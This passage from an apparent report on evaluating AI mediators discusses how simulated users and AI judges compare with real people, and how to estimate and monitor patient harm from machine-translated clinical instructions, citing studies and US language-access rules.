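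An evaluator can answer that question for a group of drivers but not for one driver. If a study randomly gives half of the drivers access to the chatbot, luck should affect both halves about equally, so the difference in successful appeals estimates the average effect of access. Lawyers who don't know the results could then judge whether the chatbot's advice was sound in each case. Comparing their judgments with what the drivers did would show how often drivers followed advice they should have rejected.

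## When simulated users and AI judges can replace people

Few developers can run a study with people after every change to their system, so many use language models instead. A model can act as a simulated user, which talks to the system as a patient or customer might, or as an AI judge, which scores the conversation afterwards. Either can fail while the other works well, since a judge may misread a realistic conversation or accurately score one that no real person would have had.

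| | Simulated user | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces | The patient, customer or disputant who talks to the system | The person who rates the result |
| Saves | Recruiting and paying participants, and exposing them to risk | Hours of reading, and the search for rare expertise |
| Check against | What real users say and achieve on the same tasks | The scores that qualified people give the same conversations |

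Replacing people can save a great deal of work. The judge used by Haznitrama and Oh gave about 900,000 yes/no verdicts on single translations, while their eleven human annotators gave 3,485. But an evaluator who replaces both users and raters may miss a problem with either replacement. If the simulated users make the task too easy and the judge marks too harshly, the final score may look about right.

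### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with language models as the patients. They used the same ten scenarios, three chatbots and two questions. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, or 300 in all.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, while fewer than 34.5% of people using the chatbots did. They chose the right service in 57.3% of conversations, and people did so in under 44.2%. The chatbots alone had chosen the right service 56.3% of the time, so the simulated patients added almost none of the difficulty that real ones did.

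The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. Real participants describe the same scenario in different ways, and some ignore the advice. A model given the same text ten times probably produces similar replies, so ten conversations may reveal little more than one.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether the scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. The table shows how much real users' accuracy rose, on average, for each one-point rise in simulated patients' accuracy. For a good simulation, this number would be close to 1.

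| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right service | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Naming a relevant condition | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The relationship was weak for the choice of service and absent for conditions. Ten scenarios per chatbot are too few for precise estimates, but even the top of every range is well below 1.

A simulation that matched people's average score could still mislead a developer, as these invented figures show:

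| Scenario | Real users who choose correctly | Simulated users who choose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden headache | 20% | 100% |
| Stomach pain | 30% | 100% |
| Back pain | 70% | 0% |
| Sore throat | 80% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A developer who relied on this simulation would work on back pain and sore throats, and leave people with a sudden headache at risk. Scaling the simulated scores up or down wouldn't help, because the average is already right.

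### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders while a language model plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

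They classified the differences under six headings:

- Communication style covers the length, politeness and variety of messages.
- Information pattern covers how much detail customers give and how early they give it.
- Clarification covers how often they express doubt, ask questions or push back.
- Error reaction covers frustration, blame and changes of approach.
- Outcome calibration compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty.
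- Evaluation compares the ratings that simulated and real customers give the agent.

Each heading has a score out of 100, and the average of the six is the User-Sim Index. The scores for the four kinds of behaviour come from comparing how often people and simulators do something:

100 × 2 × smaller rate ÷ (smaller rate + larger rate)

For example, 15.3% of real customers' messages contained a polite phrase such as "please", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. The politeness score is therefore 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48.

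The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, so 92.7 is a more realistic target than 100. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

Real customers wrote much shorter messages than the customers GPT-4o simulated. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed a name and postcode, needed several attempts to identify the order, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns.

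Such customers are easier to serve. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of human participants, but most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. The true gap may be larger, because Zhou and colleagues used an AI judge to remove participants who played their role poorly, but some real customers are also careless or uncooperative.

Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role, so the lower rates were not a sign of realism. One of the models sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

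A simulator can also be realistic in one way and not in another. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across task difficulty bands. That is not much more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people. GPT-4o might give a fair estimate of how often this agent succeeds, but it would be a poor test of how the agent handles curt customers.

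### What better prompts and training can fix

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested this persona prompt on 50 tasks.

| | Real customers | Ordinary prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
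| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But it also made the simulator too uncertain and less emotional, and moved its success rates further from people's. This shows that fixing one behavior can worsen another, though a test of one prompt on 50 tasks doesn't prove that prompting can't work.

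*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) found a similar limit in conversational search, where people look for information by chatting. With an ordinary prompt, the simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The length was easy to fix by adding examples of real messages to the prompt, which brought it down to 12.3 words.

The messages were still easy to recognise as simulated. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones and measured how often it picked out the simulated message from a random pair of one real and one simulated. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. No prompt brought the score below about 0.84, but fine-tuning a small model on real messages, which changes the model itself and not just its instructions, lowered it to 0.45.

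Three people also tried to pick out the real user in 30 trials. They were right 28 to 30 times against the ordinary simulator but only 4 to 11 times against the fine-tuned one. Guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so someone who got only 4 right probably noticed a difference but mistook the simulated user for the real one. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead take the result to mean that people couldn't tell the difference.

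Length alone did not explain how well the simulated users' searches worked. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran each query through a search engine and scored the results from 0 to 1 by how many relevant passages appeared and how near the top they were. On 116 difficult turns, real users' queries averaged 0.016.

| Source of the query | Average words | Score above real users' |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 28 | 0.136 |
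| Ordinary query cut to a realistic length | 11 | 0.071 |
| Prompt asking for short messages | 9 | 0.087 |
| Fine-tuned model | 12 | 0.014 (not significant) |

Real users found nothing relevant on 86% of these turns. On those same turns, the ordinary simulator found something relevant 57% of the time and the fine-tuned one 14%. A company that required a score of 0.05 before launch would have approved the search engine based on the ordinary simulator's results, even though the engine usually failed real users.

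The fine-tuned model's scores on individual turns correlated at only 0.44 with real users' scores, so it estimated the overall failure rate better than it predicted which searches would fail. On 41 easier turns, none of the simulators was detectably biased. The "real users" were the test's organisers, who wrote their messages for the test. People searching for their own purposes may write differently.

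In search, training closed gaps between simulated and real users that prompting did not, but the four specialised models in the customer service study remained unrealistic. One likely reason is that Zerhoudi and colleagues trained their model on messages from the same kind of task it was simulating. A hospital that wants realistic simulated patients would probably have to collect conversations with real patients first.

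### Testing an AI judge

An AI judge's scores can be consistent but wrong, so Haznitrama and Oh tested three candidate judges for their checklist method in four ways. They removed the evidence a criterion depended on, to see whether the judge would still answer "yes". They reworded criteria without changing the meaning, and reversed others so that the correct answer changed, for example from "Is the translation polite?" to "Is the translation impolite?". They also planted errors in translations to see whether the judge would catch them.

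All three candidates passed the test with missing evidence. The table shows the other results.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by rewording | Accuracy lost when criteria were reversed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 23.7 points | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.7% | 58.0 points | 81% |

DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6% when the criteria were reversed, which suggests that it tended to say "yes" whatever the question. Rewording alone would have made it look reliable, and the tendency is easy to miss when most translations are good, because "yes" is then usually right. Haznitrama and Oh chose Gemini, although it missed about one in five planted errors and was worse at catching errors of social fit than errors of meaning.

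Haznitrama and Oh also compared Gemini's verdicts with those of native speakers of the four languages. The two agreed 75.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. Pairs of annotators agreed 69% to 77% of the time in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, so Gemini agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. But the annotators did not see the original message, so they could judge whether a Korean sentence sounded cold but not whether it had the right meaning. Haznitrama and Oh left the original out because they could not find people fluent in both languages for every direction.

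Gemini also judged the translations more harshly than the annotators did. When Haznitrama and Oh used the human verdicts to correct its scores, the estimated pass rates rose by 12 to 19 points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, and by 2 points in Arabic. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how many translations people would accept.

A harsh judge can still rank systems fairly if it is equally harsh to all of them, but Gemini may not have been equally harsh. It gave its own translations scores close to those from two other AI judges, but scored two cheaper models' translations 10 to 22 points lower than those judges did. Haznitrama and Oh conclude that Gemini does not favour its own work, but unless the extra faults it found were real, scoring other models too low has the same effect on a ranking as inflating its own scores.

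AutoSim provides better evidence that a judge can rank systems. Its judge could reliably separate good systems from bad ones, but could not always distinguish systems of similar quality. It rated the results of 12 search systems, and Zerhoudi and colleagues compared its ranking with one based on assessments from NIST, the US standards institute. The two rankings put roughly 83% of pairs of systems in the same order in the 2023 collection and 95% in those for 2024 and 2025. Among the six systems closest in quality, however, the agreement in 2023 could have been due to chance.

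AI judges are less suited to rating how a conversation felt. GPT-5.1 rated the agent in the customer service conversations higher than the customers did, especially for seeming human, where the difference was 55% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than the customers about whether the task succeeded.

τ-bench's own automatic check compares the final database with the expected result, and it disagreed with customers even more. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed. Some of these may be errors in the benchmark, but a customer may also leave happy without knowing that the agent booked the wrong fare. An evaluator should compare a judge of satisfaction with customers and a judge of correctness with somebody who can inspect the booking.

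### Scripted and live conversations

Simulated users are even cheaper if they follow a script. Haznitrama and Oh tested interpreters in both scripted six-turn conversations, where each speaker's lines were fixed in advance, and live ones, where simulated users replied to the translations they received.

The scripted and live scores were usually close. Across two interpreters and six language pairs, the live score was significantly higher in four of 12 comparisons, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Haznitrama and Oh conclude that a script captures most of what live simulation measures at a fraction of the cost.

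This is useful for comparing translations, but neither kind of conversation involved real users. In a scripted version of the pharmacy conversation, the pharmacist might ask about the boy's cold even after the app had said he was constipated, so the script would hide how the misunderstanding spread. A live simulation could show this, but only if the model playing the pharmacist reacted as a pharmacist would.

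In the single-turn tests, simulated recipients broke character in between 7% and 13% of their Bengali replies, for example by refusing to discuss a topic because of the model's programming. Leaving those turns out raised the average score across all languages by only 0.3 points, perhaps because the judge was mainly scoring the translation and not the reply.

Both interpreters in the live test also had scripted scores above 90%, so they made few errors that could spread or prompt a repair. Haznitrama and Oh did not test the weaker systems live. How they wrote the checklist affected scores more than whether they used a script or a simulation. In a pilot with only five conversations per system, opening turns scored 22 to 24 points higher on the checklist for longer conversations than on the single-turn checklist.

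### Automated tests of dispute mediation

Tests of AI dispute mediators often replace both the disputants and the raters with AI. In *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) and *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), language models argue, a mediator decides when to step in, and an AI judge tracks how far the parties agree.

| | ProMediate | SoCRATES |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | Six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, each with several issues | 40 disputes based on real conflicts in eight fields, such as healthcare and business |
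| Model that plays the parties | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| What the test varies | Whether the parties compete, avoid conflict or accommodate each other | The same, plus a third party, a longer history, emotion and culture |
| Main score | Rise in agreement between the first and last ten turns | Share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator closes |
| Human check of the judge | Students agreed on which of two excerpts showed more agreement in 91% of 200 pairs | Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with two experts' ratings of 1,844 excerpts |

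SoCRATES runs each dispute with and without a mediator, and its main score is how much of the gap to full agreement left in the run without a mediator is closed by adding one. For example, if agreement reaches 0.40 out of 1 without a mediator and 0.61 with one, the mediator closed 0.21 of the remaining 0.60, or 35%. The best of the eight mediators averaged 34.4%.

The two human checks are not comparable, because it is easier to say which of two excerpts shows more agreement than to rate each one. Yun and colleagues did test ProMediate's judge against their own experts, but the correlation was only 0.37. They used their own conversations and a different rating scale, so this result may understate how well the judge works in ProMediate. A non-expert's ratings of the excerpts had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' ratings, so checking a judge against untrained raters may show little about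 how well it would match a mediator.

The evidence for the simulated disputants is weaker than the evidence for the AI judges. Students rated ProMediate's conversations 4.35 out of 5 for naturalness, and people could usually tell which of two parties in SoCRATES was supposed to be more emotional. Neither result shows that the simulated parties make concessions, take offence or walk away when real people would.

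SoCRATES also keeps only disputes that its simulated parties failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator. Real people might have settled some of them easily. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the parties, scores the agreement and is one of the mediators being tested, so any quirk of that model could affect the results through each of these roles.

The tests can still suggest what to study with people. In ProMediate, agreement among competitive parties rose by 10.7 points with the more sophisticated mediator and 6.8 points without a mediator. Among parties who avoided conflict, it rose by 13.3 points with this mediator and 17.5 without one, so mediation may sometimes do harm. In SoCRATES, mediators closed an average of 41% of the gap in disputes over transactions but only 17% in disputes within organisations. Results from a dispute over a purchase, such as the one over a jersey that Hale and Gratch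 staged, may therefore overstate how well a mediator would work in an office.

ProMediate also found almost no correlation (0.01) between an AI judge's ratings of how skilful each of the mediator's interventions was and whether agreement then improved. Liu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that good mediators sometimes have to bring disagreements into the open first. Even if that is right, the ratings can't replace measuring the outcome.

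Agreement between two automated measures is not enough to show that they can replace people either. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators on arguments from Reddit. An AI judge's scores and the hostility of simulated replies ranked six open models in nearly the same order. But none of the people in those arguments read the mediators' messages, so both measures could be wrong in the same way.

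### How to check a simulation before using it

Suppose a hospital wants to use simulated patients and receptionists to test new versions of its translation app. It could check the simulation as follows:

1. Run a small study in which real patients and receptionists use at least two versions of the app that differ clearly in quality. Include easy and hard tasks from each kind of visit.
2. Have qualified people and the AI judge score these conversations separately. This tests the judge without involving simulated users.
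3. Run the simulation on the same tasks and versions, and have people score a sample of the results. This tests the simulated users without relying on the judge.
4. Check whether the simulation ranks the versions in the same order as people do, and whether it fails on the same tasks.

The human study would need about 300 conversations per version to have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%. A study with 40 per version can confirm only that the simulation separates a good version from a much worse one, so the hospital shouldn't use the simulation to choose between two similar versions.

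The hospital also has to account for how many failures would overlap by chance. Suppose real users often fail on 10 of 40 tasks, and simulated users fail on 12, including 4 of those 10. Picking 12 tasks at random would find 3 of the 10 on average (12 × 10 ÷ 40), so this simulation is little better than picking at random. If it found 9 of the 10, the hospital could use it to decide which tasks to test with people next.

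If the hospital uses the human conversations to improve the simulation, it needs new ones to test the result. Otherwise the test may only measure how well the simulation has learned those particular conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the two sets separate and reporting behaviour, task outcomes and user ratings separately.

The hospital can then use the simulation for the languages, tasks and differences in quality that the check covered. For example, it could run 1,000 simulated bookings overnight to see whether an update has broken something, then ask people to try the tasks that fail. If the hospital adds a new language or starts using the app for telephone calls, it needs new human conversations before it can rely on simulated ones for them.

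## Estimating the harm that follows from a failed exchange

A study with people, or a well-checked simulation, can show how often an AI mediator fails but rarely how often somebody gets hurt, because serious harm is uncommon and usually happens after the study ends. An evaluator can still estimate harm by dividing the path from error to injury into steps and measuring as many of them as possible. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff often use machine translation for the written instructions patients take home.

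### From error to harm in four steps

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) translated 20 common instructions into seven languages. One told patients that their level of the blood thinner Coumadin was too high and to stop taking it until a doctor had reviewed the results, but the Chinese version told them to stop taking soybean.

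A translation hurts somebody only if it contains a serious error, nobody notices the error, somebody acts on it, and the action does damage. In this case, the doctor can't read Chinese, the patient gives up tofu but keeps taking the drug, and the drug causes a bleed. The Armenian version of another instruction told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. Somebody would almost certainly notice that error before acting on it.

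An evaluator can estimate the number of harmful actions by multiplying:

harmful actions = messages × share with a critical error × share of those errors that go unnoticed × share of unnoticed errors that people act on

Suppose a hospital translates 1,000 discharge instructions and 2% contain a critical error. If 70% of these 20 errors go unnoticed, 14 remain, and if people act on 30% of those, there are about four harmful actions. If one in ten such actions injures a patient, the hospital can expect one injury for roughly every 2,400 instructions. Acting on an error can also mean doing nothing, as when a translation leaves out a warning and the patient doesn't call a doctor.

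| Situation | Critical errors | Unnoticed | Acted on | Harmful actions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 70% | 30% | 4.2 |
| Better translation | 1% | 70% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Better translation with errors that are harder to spot | 1% | 90% | 30% | 2.7 |
| An aid that helps staff check translations | 2% | 35% | 30% | 2.1 |
| A phone call before patients change their medicines | 2% | 70% | 10% | 1.4 |
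| A language that the system translates badly | 8% | 70% | 30% | 16.8 |

Halving any one rate halves the result, so the best safeguard is the one that can cut the rate it targets by the largest proportion at a reasonable cost. In this example, that is the phone call, which cuts its target rate by two thirds. In the third row, translation improves but errors become harder to spot, which cancels part of the gain, so an evaluator should measure all three rates again after a change.

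The estimate is only as good as the rates used to calculate it. If the evaluator knows only that critical errors occur in 1% to 8% of instructions, that 50% to 90% of those errors go unnoticed and that people act on 10% to 50% of the unnoticed ones, the estimate ranges from 0.5 to 36 harmful actions per 1,000 instructions.

### The harm of having no translation

Four harmful actions may still be fewer than would occur without the system. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

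Suppose the same 1,000 patients get their instructions in English, and 10% miss something critical. If 30% of those do something harmful as a result, there would be 30 harmful actions, about seven times as many as with the translation. But people who can't read a document know they haven't understood it, and many will ask a relative or call the hospital. If this cut the 30% to 5%, there would be 5 harmful actions, and the translation would bring little benefit. The comparison depends heavily on what patients do when they know they need help, so an evaluator should measure that too.

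A randomised study of consent to cancer treatment suggests that translated text can help even when an interpreter is present. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026), 91 Bengali or Sylheti speakers in London took part in a simulated consultation about myeloma, a blood cancer, with an interpreter. Of those who received a consent form in both Bengali and English, 60% understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 35% of those whose form was only in English. A professional had translated the form, so the result shows the value of a good translation, not of machine translation in particular.

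### How often clinical translations contain serious errors

The 2% in the example matches an early estimate for Spanish. Taira and colleagues report that Khoong and colleagues studied Google Translate in 2019 and found potential for harm in 2% of Spanish and 8% of Chinese translations of discharge instructions.

Those figures are per sentence, while the example is per instruction. If errors are independent and each sentence has a 2% chance of a harmful one, a ten-sentence instruction has an 18% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An evaluator who confuses the two units could underestimate the number of patients at risk by a factor of nine.

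Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) reported both in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They took 34 instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families, divided them into 148 sections, and had professional translators score AI and human translations without knowing which was which. The table shows the share of translations with at least one error likely to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

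| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The professional translations also contained many such errors, so comparing AI with a perfect translation would make the AI look worse than it is. The difference in Spanish was not statistically significant.

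An average across languages would hide the failure in Somali. If 95% of a hospital's translated sections were in Spanish and 5% in Somali, about 11% of all sections would contain an error that mattered, which might look tolerable even though almost every Somali-speaking family would get a faulty document. Groups who speak the same language can also fare differently, as Ouvia's lower ratings from Black American senders suggest.

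The system in Seattle was a specialised translation model, and large language models often do better. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, found potential for clinical harm in at most 6% of cases with ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate, though both were less accurate in Russian than in Spanish or Chinese. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, found that GPT-4o matched professional translators in Bengali and Spanish, but in Armenian it scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality and the professionals scored 3.6. Current models probably make fewer errors, but a hospital can't assume that they have improved equally in every language.

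Speech may be riskier than text. In *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026) compared the app with interpreters in six languages, using 14 extracts of doctors' speech from real appointments, including the "ums". A clinician found significant errors in 33.3% of the app's versions and 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese but 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. With only 14 extracts per language, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between app and interpreters is large.

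### Do people notice the errors and act on them?

None of these studies tracked patients after they went home, so they give no rates for the later steps. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studied whether doctors would stop a bad translation before it reached a patient. In the study, 65 doctors who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They decided first without help, and then with either a backtranslation or a label from a model that estimated how much of the meaning had survived.

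Doctors with the labels made better decisions overall, after weighting for confidence, while doctors with backtranslations were better at catching the most dangerous errors. Bilingual doctors had judged nine of the translations to carry at least a moderate clinical risk, but the model gave only two of these its lowest label and gave two others its highest. A hospital that wants to prevent harm might therefore prefer backtranslation.

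Hibbs and colleagues tested how translation errors affect readers by giving 121 participants a booklet about myeloma treatment before a simulated consultation. Each participant read a version translated by either Google Translate or a professional. Independent assessors found 11 critical errors in the machine translation and 1 in the professional one. For example, a line saying that the medicine would help kill as many myeloma cells as possible became an instruction to the patient to kill them. Yet the two groups understood the aim of the treatment at similar rates, 16% with the machine translation and 15% with the professional one.

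This doesn't show that the errors were harmless, because the study was too small to rule out a large difference in either direction, and many of the errors may not have affected the passage about the aim of treatment. The low scores in both groups are more informative. Fewer than half of each group correctly answered a true-or-false question about whether the medicines could cure the disease completely, which is worse than guessing. An estimate that starts from translation errors will miss the harm that follows when people misunderstand an accurate translation.

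### What small studies cannot show

A study that finds no harm may have been too small to detect it. If 1% of cases led to harm, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no harm in 300 cases is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate of about 1%. For *n* cases without harm, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

In the hospital example, the rate of harmful actions was 0.42%. At that rate, a study of 300 patients would have a 28% chance of including no harmful actions. The hospital would need about 710 cases without a harmful action to rule out a rate that high.

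Wu and colleagues found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations, while Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot both made some. But they tested only 12 translations per tool, so ChatGPT-4's true rate could be as high as 22%. Even that limit is too low, because the 12 translations came from only four English texts, each translated into three languages. If a text is easy to translate, all three versions may be free of harmful errors, and together they provide little more evidence than one.

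Comparing two systems takes far more cases. A study would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 4.2 to 2.1 harmful actions per 1,000. Detecting the corresponding fall in critical errors, from 2% to 1%, would take about 2,300 translations per group and would not require follow-up. This difference is the main practical reason to measure the steps separately.

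### Ratings, planted errors and incident reports

Severity ratings are the easiest way to estimate which errors could cause harm. Human raters can find problems that automatic scores miss. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a study in which automatic scores often missed mistranslated medication instructions and mistakes involving negation or urgency.

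Raters have to guess what a patient would do after reading a mistranslation. In the scoring guide that Martos and colleagues used, "changes in poetry" counted as an error that impairs care because the original warned of changes in sensation after surgery. A patient would probably realise that something was wrong. Ratings that ignore this will tend to overestimate the harm from absurd errors, so evaluators should rate separately how bad an error would be and how easily a reader would notice it. Raters also disagree with each other. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, agreement was only moderate in five of the six languages.

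Planted errors are useful for measuring how many mistakes people catch, because the evaluator knows where every mistake is. But the evaluator also chooses how obvious the errors are, which affects how vigilant users appear. The extra errors may also make people more watchful than usual. The system's own error rate has to be measured on a random sample of real output.

Incident reports record harm that has happened, and they can reveal failures that nobody thought to test. But somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the mediator and report it. When a misunderstanding goes undetected, the resulting harm usually goes unnoticed too, and a patient who struggles with English may find it hard to complain. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. If reports rise after a hospital introduces an easier form in several languages, the system may be no more dangerous than before.

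### Harm that appears late or falls on somebody else

A misunderstanding can enter a medical record and affect care long after the conversation. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) studied AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. The researchers recorded five scripted consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver, in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting what patients or caregivers had said, the first scribe carried over 8 and the second carried over all 10.

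In one consultation, the clinician asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes then recorded that the patient had no black stools. A doctor who read either note months later would have no reason to ask about them.

A patient can also be harmed when the note is correct. In another consultation, the clinician said to take two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both scribes wrote "six", so Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an error that did not spread. But a patient who followed the interpreter could take 12 tablets a day instead of 8, and an auditor who checked only the notes would find nothing wrong. Twenty scripted mistakes are too few to estimate rates, but they show that an evaluator has to check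 both the record and what the patient was told.

A failed exchange can harm someone who took no part in it. The instructions in the Seattle study were for children's care, so a parent would read the mistranslation and a child would suffer the consequences. If a patient with an infectious disease misunderstands when to stay at home, colleagues may fall ill. Carpuat and colleagues recommend considering such indirect stakeholders, including whole language communities. Before a study starts, the evaluator should list who could be affected and how soon, and plan the follow-up accordingly, because a call after two days may reveal a wrong dose but not a cancer check missed six months later.

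### Monitoring after release

Small studies miss rare harm, so evaluation has to continue once the system is in use. A hospital could choose conversations at random each month and contact the patient and clinician within a few days. A human interpreter would ask the patient to explain in their own words what they are taking and when they would seek help, and someone else would ask the clinician what the patient should be doing. If the answers differ, a reviewer can look for the cause in the recording. Slator's *Research Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* reports on a similar proposal to test whether patients can identify safe behaviour after reading their instructions.

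The hospital should sample more heavily from less common languages and high-risk conversations, then adjust for this when it calculates an overall rate. It should also report how many people it couldn't reach, since patients who are back in hospital may be the hardest to contact.

Some conversations should go to a human interpreter straight away. Reasonable triggers include a change of dose, a consent decision, a second failed attempt to clear up a misunderstanding, or a request from either party. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation may be acceptable for low-risk tasks such as scheduling appointments, but only in languages where it meets rigorous standards. The hospital also needs to record how long people wait for the interpreter and how many give up, because referring conversations to an interpreter could itself cause harmful delays.

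Before release, staff should agree on the threshold at which they will stop using the system, because they have less reason then to explain away bad results. For example, a hospital that will tolerate an undetected critical misunderstanding in 1% of conversations might check 100 conversations a month and suspend the app if four or more contain one.

| True rate | Chance of suspending the app in a given month |
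|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 74% |

This rule would usually catch a severe failure within two months but could easily miss a doubling of the rate, so the hospital should also keep a running total over several months. Even if the app stayed at the tolerated rate, the rule would have about a 20% chance of raising a false alarm over a year. The hospital should apply the rule to each language separately, with enough conversations in each, and one serious injury should trigger an immediate investigation whatever the count. The hospital also needs a replacement ready, because if suspending the app leaves patients with only English instructions, stopping could do more harm than continuing with extra checks.

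### The US rule on reviewing machine translation

In the United States, 45 CFR 92.201 requires healthcare providers covered by Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language (eCFR, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, as of 20 July 2026). Discharge instructions would normally need this review.

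It is less clear how the rule applies to live speech. According to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, the US health department (HHS) describes machine translation as text-based, and nobody can review a spoken translation before the patient hears it. The rule separately requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter when interpretation is needed. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* argues that the framework does not clearly include or exclude AI.

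KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a final HHS rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act that drops disparate impact, the principle that a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects even if nobody intended them. This could make it harder to challenge a provider whose translation system works well in Spanish but badly in Somali.

The translation rule requires language services to be accurate and timely but sets no maximum error rate. It doesn't require providers to record how many errors reviewers find or miss, whether patients understand the translation, or what happens to them afterwards. A hospital could therefore comply without knowing any of the rates needed to estimate how often errors harm patients.

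When professional linguists reviewed and edited GPT-4o's translations in the study by Brewster and colleagues, the overall quality was similar to or better than that of fully professional translations in all six languages. This took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. But the Somali results are a reason for caution. GPT-4o's Somali translations were among its worst, yet linguists spent only 3.9 minutes editing each one, and the edited versions scored lower than professional ones for accuracy and fluency. The linguists may have accepted too much of the model's output. A hospital could test this by planting a few known errors in translations awaiting review, counting how many the reviewers catch in each language, and removing any they miss before patients see them.
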